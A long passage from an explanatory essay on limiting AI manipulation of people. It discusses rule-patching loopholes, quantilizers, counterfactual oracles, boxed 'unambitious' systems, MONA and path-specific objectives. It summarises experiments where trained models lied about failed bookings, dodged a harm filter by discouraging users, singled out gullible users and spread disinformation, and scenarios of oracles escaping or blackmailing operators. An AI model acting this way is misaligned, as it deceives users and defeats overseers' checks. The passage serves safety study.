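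Armstrong hoped the same method could extend much further. Given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people, a system might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. In Ada's case, the designer would present the bans on lying, selective truth and artificial deadlines as examples of a broader prohibition, and hope that the system also leaves her daughter's career alone.

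A commenter argued for optimism on the grounds that neural networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits their examples, and a loophole complicates a pattern by adding an exception. For example, "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break vases unless they are blue". Another commenter thought the vase example was unfair to programmers, who seldom write such narrow rules. This commenter compared them to a grandfather who shouts at a child for breaking a white vase, and said the child doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed.

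The method fails when the bad lesson is simpler than the good one. If a person presses a button to reward a system, "make the person press the button" fits every example and is simpler than any description of good behaviour. Armstrong raised this danger himself, asking how to stop a system from simply learning to manipulate the human. In Ada's case, a system might learn "avoid whatever the compliance department notices". That pattern fits all the rules so far, because the department wrote each one after noticing something.

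Armstrong has since commented that he no longer really agrees with the post, though he didn't say there which parts he rejects. Another commenter mentioned an early case in which a program did not learn the intended lesson from new rules. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. Several times, the organisers changed the rules to stop its strategies, and it found similar ones that the new rules allowed. But Eurisko's task was to win under whatever rules it had, which did not require working out what the organisers wanted.

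### Could a wider membrane replace the extra rules?

A designer could widen the membrane instead of adding rules around it. But the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* raises a dilemma. A narrow membrane permits harm, while with a wide one, whether an action is allowed depends entirely on implied consent.

If Ada's membrane encloses only her body and mind, the system can neglect the plots next door and buy out her friends without crossing it. If the designer widens it to include her house, her view, her friendships and her daughter's plans, a neighbour who paints a fence crosses it, and so does a friend who moves away. To permit the neighbour's and friend's actions but forbid the system's, the designer would have to ask what Ada would agree to. That requires knowing her preferences, which Critch hoped membranes would make unnecessary.

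There are useful membranes between these extremes. Property law forbids strangers to cross Ada's fence, and nobody has to work out how she feels about each stranger. This protects her from trespassers but not from an ugly view. The dilemma shows only that widening a membrane requires more and more exceptions. One participant suggested treating a family or a friendship as a living system with its own membrane, and giving such groups some weight alongside individuals. This would cover some attempts to isolate Ada, but it would also require deciding when her daughter may leave home.

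Another participant conjectured that someone will be able to prove a general version of the dilemma. Nearly every property that a rule could require of a membrane without mentioning what is inside would be either too weak to keep an adversary from damaging the interior, or so strict that it frustrates what the being inside prefers. This is a counting argument, and the participant admitted that such arguments have been criticised lately. We can infer little from it about a property that someone has chosen carefully, just as programmers can write working programs even though hardly any random strings of characters are working programs. But programmers know what they want a program to do, and someone who chooses a property of Ada's membrane without considering her preferences is closer to picking at random.

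In the hardest case in the discussion, Bob wants to hurt a man called Steve, and remembers him well enough to know what kind of minds Steve would care about. Bob has an AI system create such minds and make them suffer, without ever telling Steve. Nothing reaches Steve's body or senses, and he behaves exactly as he would have otherwise, so the case involves no infiltration and adds no prediction error. Bob also doesn't need to look inside Steve's membrane, because he uses only his own memories.

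This arguably harms Steve, since most parents would consider themselves harmed if their children were secretly tortured, though some people would deny it because his experience doesn't change. The created minds are certainly victims. If they have membranes, a rule that protected every mind would forbid at least the physical ways of hurting them, but it would still permit the system to make them miserable by choosing what they hear.

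The commenter who proposed the case agreed that a designer could write a rule against it, but worried more about a system that is cleverer than its designers and already has the goal of hurting Steve. The designers can block every attack they think of, but the system will find others, just as it might find a way out of a sealed computer that every human tester had failed to escape. The system could have this goal without anyone deliberately programming it in. The commenter imagined a system built to carry out the combined wishes of humanity, in which a few fanatics who believe that heretics deserve torture dominate the result.

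The commenter concluded that designers should prevent a system from ever acquiring the goal of hurting Steve, for example by giving each person a meaningful say over which preferences about them it adopts. They did not claim that membranes are useless against less capable or less hostile systems. This seems right, and most systems that influence people will not be hostile. The property company's system has no goal of hurting Ada, but it too may search for options that its designers never considered, and it may hurt her anyway.

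### When a series of rules ends

Rules don't have to cover every harmful action. They are sufficient once the best permitted action is a harmless one. If $u(a)$ is the system's score for action $a$, $H$ is the set of harmful actions and $F$ is the set of forbidden ones, this means

$$\max_{a \in H \setminus F} u(a) \;<\; \max_{a \notin H \cup F} u(a)$$

The left side is the score of the best harmful action the rules still allow, and the right side is the score of the best harmless action they allow. In Ada's case, the right side is 3. With the original six options, the left side falls below 3 only after the fifth rule, which removes the last harmful option. It rises to 6.8 once the system's options include the job for her daughter, if that counts as harmful.

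A designer can also raise the right side. If the company rewarded the system only for sellers who were still pleased a year later, an honest offer might score 8.5. The rules against forgery and lying would then be enough, because selected truths score only 8. This depends on how the company finds out whether sellers are pleased. If it asks them, the system has a reason to influence their answers.

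The series of added rules can also end if the system's options stop changing. Designers have time to finish if the system can only do things they have already examined and doesn't become more capable. In Arbital's story, the problem returns each time the system discovers something new.

Arbital therefore recommends a list of allowed actions over a list of forbidden ones, so that a new option is forbidden until somebody approves it. The system in Ada's case might be allowed to send her one letter with a price, recent sale prices nearby and a reply form. Finding people jobs is not on the list, so her daughter's career would be protected without anybody having to think of it.

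This works well for a narrow task, but the system can still carry out allowed actions in harmful ways. It could choose which recent sales to mention, or send its letter the week after Ada's husband dies. The designer could fix the date and the method of choosing the sales, but with enough such rules the system does little more than fill in a form. That would be good enough in many cases, but the company could then use a form instead of the system.

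A list of allowed actions is much less useful for a general assistant. The list has to include "answer the user's question", which covers honest advice as well as nearly all the manipulation the earlier rules were meant to prevent. A list also excludes good actions nobody has thought of yet, which are part of what people want from a capable system.

### Blocking one kind of manipulation in training

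Arbital's argument is about a system that plans, but training can have the same effect without planning. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so if a developer blocks one rewarded behaviour, training can strengthen another.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training models to please simulated users. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. It talked to users played by another model, which rated its answers. The researchers then trained it to behave more as it had in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and less as it had in the lowest-rated sixteenth, and repeated the process.

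In one setting, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave the model bad ratings when it admitted it. The model soon learned to say it had made the booking. Sometimes it instead discouraged the user from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to read the conversations and remove any that it judged harmful before they could serve as training examples. They told GPT-4o-mini that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was an example of deception. With this filter in place, the model being trained learned to steer users away from booking instead of lying about bookings, and the filter often failed to recognise this as a problem.

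This is close to the prediction on Arbital. The model didn't have to invent the subtler method, because it had already used it before the filter existed. The filter only removed the alternatives. The change may have been an improvement for users in some respects, since giving up on a flight is better than turning up at the airport without a ticket. But a user who gives up may never find out what happened, as they would have at the airport.

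The filters often reduced harmful behaviour in other settings, though none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In simulated therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests might have underestimated the problem.

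A rule against using information about people's weaknesses might not have helped much either. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to behave well with nearly everyone else. In that experiment, it could read in their profiles that they were gullible. In a variation with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use that. In another variation, both kinds of user began with identical messages. The model learned to tell them apart during the conversation, though not very accurately, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

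These results are less certain because the users were simulated. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and Williams and colleagues say that their settings show what can happen but not how often. There is also some evidence from real users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes 2025 work by Han and colleagues, who trained a model to predict positive reactions from people using a live product. They reported a gain, but also pressure to exploit the measure, which they had to balance against helpfulness and safety.

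A more recent experiment measured how a penalty for one fault can create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, started from a common problem with reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would. These models tend to favour long answers, so chatbots trained on them become wordy. The researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

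Here $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They trained a small language model with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8.

As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused both changes. This is probably because hedging takes up space and reward models give higher scores to answers that sound confident. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the damage.

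Overconfidence can persuade people of things that aren't true, even though it isn't manipulation. The experiment also gives some evidence that pressure doesn't increase every available fault, since the researchers found no significant increase in how often the model changed its answer to agree with a user.

Developers often test such fixes by checking the corrected reward model on a fixed collection of existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this method can't detect this kind of substitution. They construct four situations in which any score based on the collection is the same in all four, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. The fix works in the first, works but adds a new fault in the second, replaces the old fault with another in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth, making the answers worse. The results differ because a newly trained model gives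 answers that aren't in the collection. In the same way, testing a new rule on old sales letters could show that it penalises lies, but not what Ada's system will do when it may no longer lie.

The solution is to train the model with the fix and then check its answers for faults, including ones the fix didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such fixes, and none reported all the evidence needed to show that a fault had gone without another replacing it. Even a complete test covers only the faults on its list. If a developer measures length, confidence and flattery, the pressure could still have moved to a fault they didn't measure.

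Flattery has been hard to correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all five reward models it tested scored answers too highly when they agreed with the user, and that simple corrections that help with some other biases don't work well on this one. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training increases flattery when agreeable answers are overrepresented among those that earn high rewards. A penalty on one kind of compliment would leave other agreeable answers in that high-reward group. A broader correction can work better. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports one that made reward models less likely to prefer flattering but wrong answers in a test designed to fool them.

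Models can also break a rule. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. The instruction did not stop the models from lying and the training rewarded what worked, so they broke the rule instead of looking for permitted alternatives.

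The best evidence that penalties can generalise comes from programming. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers penalised a model whenever they detected it exploiting a loophole instead of solving the task. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on two sets of problems not used in training, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. The model seems to have learned something broader than avoiding one loophole, which is what Armstrong hoped for. But it is much easier to check whether a program solves a problem than whether Ada sold her house for good reasons. A penalty for manipulation can apply only where the manipulation is recognised, and the filter in the booking experiment often missed it.

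## Can limiting the search for influence work where more rules fail?

Each added rule leaves the property company's system with the same reason to influence Ada. A designer could instead change the search, so that the system puts less effort into finding ways to influence her or gains nothing by finding one. The system might then never come up with the job for her daughter, and nobody would have to anticipate that option.

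Several researchers have worked out designs of this kind. Most were worried about a very capable system escaping or seizing power, but their designs also apply to influence through permitted channels.

### Picking from what people ordinarily do

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer supplies a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the letters that human estate agents write. The quantilizer ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. If $q$ is 0.01, it sends one of the best 1% of ordinary letters, whereas an unrestricted system would send the most effective letter it could devise.

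Write $\gamma(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ in ordinary behaviour. The quantilizer spreads its choices over a fraction $q$ of that behaviour, so it picks $a$ with probability at most $\gamma(a)/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

Suppose 1 ordinary message in 100,000 is gravely manipulative. The best 1% of 100,000 messages is 1,000, and the manipulative one may well be among them, because manipulation often works. If it is, the quantilizer picks it 1 time in 1,000, which is the limit. Over a million messages, people would send about 10 gravely manipulative ones, and the quantilizer could send about 1,000. A system that always chose the most effective message might send a million.

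The limit also covers harms that nobody has foreseen, as long as they are rare in ordinary behaviour. If one estate agent in a million would find a homeowner's daughter a job in another city to get a sale, the quantilizer will do it at most one time in 10,000, even if nobody has decided whether it is manipulation.

The protection depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour is. If 2% of estate agents' letters are misleading, the best 1% could all be misleading, and the limit guarantees nothing. The company also has a reason to keep lowering $q$, since a smaller fraction sells more houses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the example, the guarantee no longer holds at $q = 0.00001$, where the best fraction may contain only the manipulative message.

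Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose three letters do harm only in combination, and the quantilizer chooses each one separately from its best 1%. Each choice can make the harmful letter 100 times as likely as usual, so the harmful series can become 100³, or a million, times as likely. Having the system choose all three letters together restores the limit of 100 but leaves less room to improve on what people do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives a reasonably fast algorithm, but it assumes that the harms are independent, which is doubtful if a homeowner's confidence wears down a little with every letter.

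A quantilizer might also hand its work to a system without such limits. MIRI argues in its summary that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the distribution. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Many estate agents presumably now ask a chatbot to write their letters, so a distribution based on their behaviour would include handing the job to a system that searches harder.

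### Answers that nobody reads

Picking the best of 100 ordinary letters takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, bits of selection. A designer can similarly limit an oracle, a system that can only answer questions, by restricting the answers it may give. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe this design and a second, less obvious one. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would gain by escaping, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it.

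A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no", so it can't give the answer that would free it. It must also maximize only the reward for its next answer, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that look harmless. Two oracles that each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer could also split a dangerous message between them, unless somebody can check the first half before asking for the second.

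An oracle that must choose from a short list of answers can't make elaborate arguments, but it can still steer a simple decision with very little information. One bit was enough to control the buyer who obeys every "scarce" message. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for this design are those where giving an answer makes it come true. For example, a property company might ask which homeowner will sell first and then pressure whomever the oracle names. The oracle can then be right by naming anyone who would give in.

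The second design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to influence the reader. Occasionally, at random, the answer goes to an automatic judge and no person ever sees it. The judge waits to find out what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. At all other times, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read what it wrote. Its reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $o$ is the oracle's answer, $F$ is the true value, and $S$ is a score that is highest on average when $o$ is the expected value of $F$. $I_E$ is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 if somebody does. An answer that persuades its reader therefore earns nothing, because the oracle gets zero whenever there is a reader. When it can earn something, there is nobody to persuade, and its best answer is an accurate forecast.

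Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would make 6 if nobody read the prediction, an oracle rewarded for accurate predictions that people read would do best to predict 10.5, because reading it would change the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6.

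The drawback is that the company then makes 7.8, so people who read the forecast get a wrong number. In the experiment, the error fell to zero for answers nobody read, but not for answers that were read. Readers get an honest forecast of what would have happened if they hadn't read it, which is of limited use when reading the forecast changes the outcome a lot.

The design also needs questions that an automatic judge can settle. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be willing to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. If the answer is hidden, they must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the unread answer exists only in the oracle's planning model of the world, so real users never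 have to go without an answer.

None of this restrains the person asking. The property company could show a counterfactual oracle 1,000 draft letters and ask, for each, how likely Ada would be to sell if she received it. The oracle has no incentive to mislead the company, so it would answer as accurately as it could. The company would then do the search itself by picking the letter with the highest probability and sending it to Ada.

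### A system that stops caring when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, put the system in a sealed room with one human operator. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the system maximises only the rewards of the current episode. Anything it causes outside the room happens after its last reward, so it gains nothing by planning for those effects.

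The system first has to learn that this is how its rewards work. It might instead believe that its reward depends on a memory cell in the computer, and that tricking the operator could set off events outside that later change the cell. Cohen and colleagues discourage such beliefs by penalising models of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode, since keeping track of events outside the room should take extra memory. They prove that, if this assumption holds and the penalty is severe enough, the system will probably eventually settle on models in which influencing the outside world doesn't increase its reward. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over. Their arguments about its behaviour before then are only informal, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run on any real computer.

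The operator remains exposed to the system throughout. The system has an incentive to give the operator a convincing answer, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the answer will be correct only as far as the operator can tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one. They don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistake later and try again. For example, a team could ask in the next episode for the best argument against the proposal. They take the possibility of blackmail more seriously, where the system threatens to cause harm outside the room unless the operator rewards it. They reply that the system can act outside only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing.

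That reply is less convincing for ordinary use, because people would build such a system to get answers they can act on. If the operator carries out a persuasive but faulty plan for a city's water supply, the damage happens after the door opens, even though the system gains nothing from it.

*MONA* (2025) applies a similar idea to training AI systems. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects. Suppose the property company's system lets the plots next to Ada's decay, and she sells six months later. In ordinary training for long-term results, the sale would make the system more likely to neglect plots again. Under this method, the decision to neglect them earns approval only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea at the time.

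*MONA* describes the result as a trade in which the designer gets less multi-step cheating but still faces single-step cheating, which is easier to deal with. Much influence, however, takes only a single step. An agent can still earn reward for a letter that frightens Ada into signing on the day it arrives, or for an explanation that makes the overseer approve of a bad plan.

### Ignoring effects on what people want

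A system that must plan ahead could still ignore one kind of consequence. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as delicate because it is hard to say what state they should be in and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. They train the system on a score that leaves out whatever it achieves by changing these delicate parts.

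To calculate this score for an action $a$, the designer first chooses a harmless default action, $\bar a$, and estimates what the delicate part, $Z$, would have been after it. The system then gets

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}) \quad\text{instead of}\quad U(a, Z_a)$$

The simplest example is a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary robot pushes the person and collects 10. If the person's position counts as delicate, the robot calculates its score as though the person were still on the path, so pushing would not raise its score and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, because the method only stops it from using the person's position as a means to an end.

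In Ada's case, the score for each letter would use the preferences she would have had after receiving, say, a plain price list, so making her dislike her street would earn nothing. In this sense, the system does not intend to change what she wants. It can still do so by accident, as Farquhar and colleagues show in a simulated news service. The recommenders earn a point whenever a user clicks on an article, and users become more interested in whatever topics they see. When the training treated preferences as delicate, users' tastes drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics more often.

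Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and others pull them in many directions. But they also say that the articles that best match someone's present views might radicalise them. In that case, a recommender designed only to match those views would radicalise the person without any incentive to do so. Proving that something is stable remains an open problem.

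The designer again has to list what to protect. Letting the neighbouring plots decay may work by lowering the price that other buyers would offer Ada, without changing what she wants, so a score that ignores only effects through her preferences would still reward it. The designer would have to mark her surroundings as delicate too, then her friendships, then her daughter's career. Marking everything would make the system useless, because even an honest offer works only by changing what Ada knows. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision. The designer also needs a causal model of the person, because beyond a single step, experiments alone can't separate effects that run through the delicate part from other effects.

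### Making people harder to influence

Instead of changing the system, we could strengthen the people it might influence. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* wanted to use technology to make membranes better at self-defence, as well as having AI systems respect them. According to one comment in that discussion, people who find others distracting should usually become less distractible, except where self-defence is not enough, such as against an airhorn in the ear. The reasons given are that boundaries are hard to know and that a duty to respect any boundary someone claims would be easy to exploit.

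Experiments in 2026 give some idea of how well people can defend themselves against AI persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100, and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as AI, which nearly everyone knew anyway. When the label came with the chatbot's instructions, including an instruction to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3. This is close to the halving Orchinik and Rand found with a general warning.

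Warnings during the conversation had the largest effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them saw on-screen warnings that labelled each manipulative tactic, explained how it worked and named the aim behind it. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for everyone else, a reduction of 78%.

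However, the labels came from the chatbot's own plan, which a real manipulator would not hand over. When Smith and colleagues tried an independent detector, its agreement score was below 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure has the same weakness, since it relies on the operator to report the chatbot's instructions truthfully. They want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

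Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a defence that doesn't need the manipulator's cooperation. A separate AI model follows the conversation and warns the user when it detects flattery, a bias towards one brand or certain other tactics. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations they received without the defence, and 53.7% with immediate warnings. Neither warnings that also required a written response nor teaching people about the tactics beforehand helped significantly, but with 150 participants in five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

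Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warnings didn't measurably improve their awareness. The watchdog seems to have changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation, so they might be as vulnerable as before without it. It may also do worse against a more careful manipulator. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), AI agents that planned their manipulation in advance scored lower on measures designed to detect it, and simulated users complied with them more often.

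Warnings work less well against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but they remained about as sure they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. The labels Smith and colleagues tested also changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their intention to follow its advice, though the difference was milder.

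All these defences guard against persuasion in conversation. They would not have helped the two companies that adopted the worse file format, because both already understood the promise. They would also do little for people who depend on an automated economy. A personal watchdog could warn people that their supplier was becoming too powerful, but they would still need that supplier for food.

### Does selection bring the pressure back?

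A system that doesn't search for influence can still be chosen because it happens to have some. Suppose the property company has a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ write 100 letters, tests each on a few homeowners and sends the most successful one to everybody. If 1 in 1,000 of the quantilizer's letters is gravely manipulative, there is nearly a 10% chance that the batch contains at least one. If manipulation works, that letter will tend to do best in the test, and the company will then send it to the whole city. The quantilizer has stayed within its limit, but that limit doesn't restrict the company's own search for the most successful letter.

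The same can happen to an oracle. Its developers might train ten versions only on answers that nobody reads, then release the one whose answers users liked best. That choice selects for pleasing readers, even though the training gave none of the versions a reason to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues' simulated news service shows that a developer can do something about this during training. The recommenders learned from clicks and also competed with one another, and at regular intervals copies of the best replaced the worst. When the researchers applied their correction to the score that decided which recommenders to copy, users' tastes drifted less than with the ordinary score. The simulation was simple, but it suggests that a designer has to remove the reward for influence from every stage at which one system can replace another, including the tests that decide which version to release.

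When products compete for customers, no designer controls the score. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them over ones that push back. A company that trained its assistant to ignore its effect on users' opinions of themselves might therefore lose users to a company that didn't. It would also face rivals that train for sales directly. Language models became more deceptive when researchers trained them to win over simulated customers. There is little direct evidence on how strongly competition between real assistants selects for influence.

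Warnings may reduce this pressure even when they don't protect the person who reads them. In the flattery experiment, people who saw the more explicit warnings were less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. If a company loses customers or is fined because of a system's hidden aims, it has less reason to build such a system. The effect on people's stated willingness to return was small, though, at 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, and participants in the flattery experiment had no less flattering chatbot to switch to.
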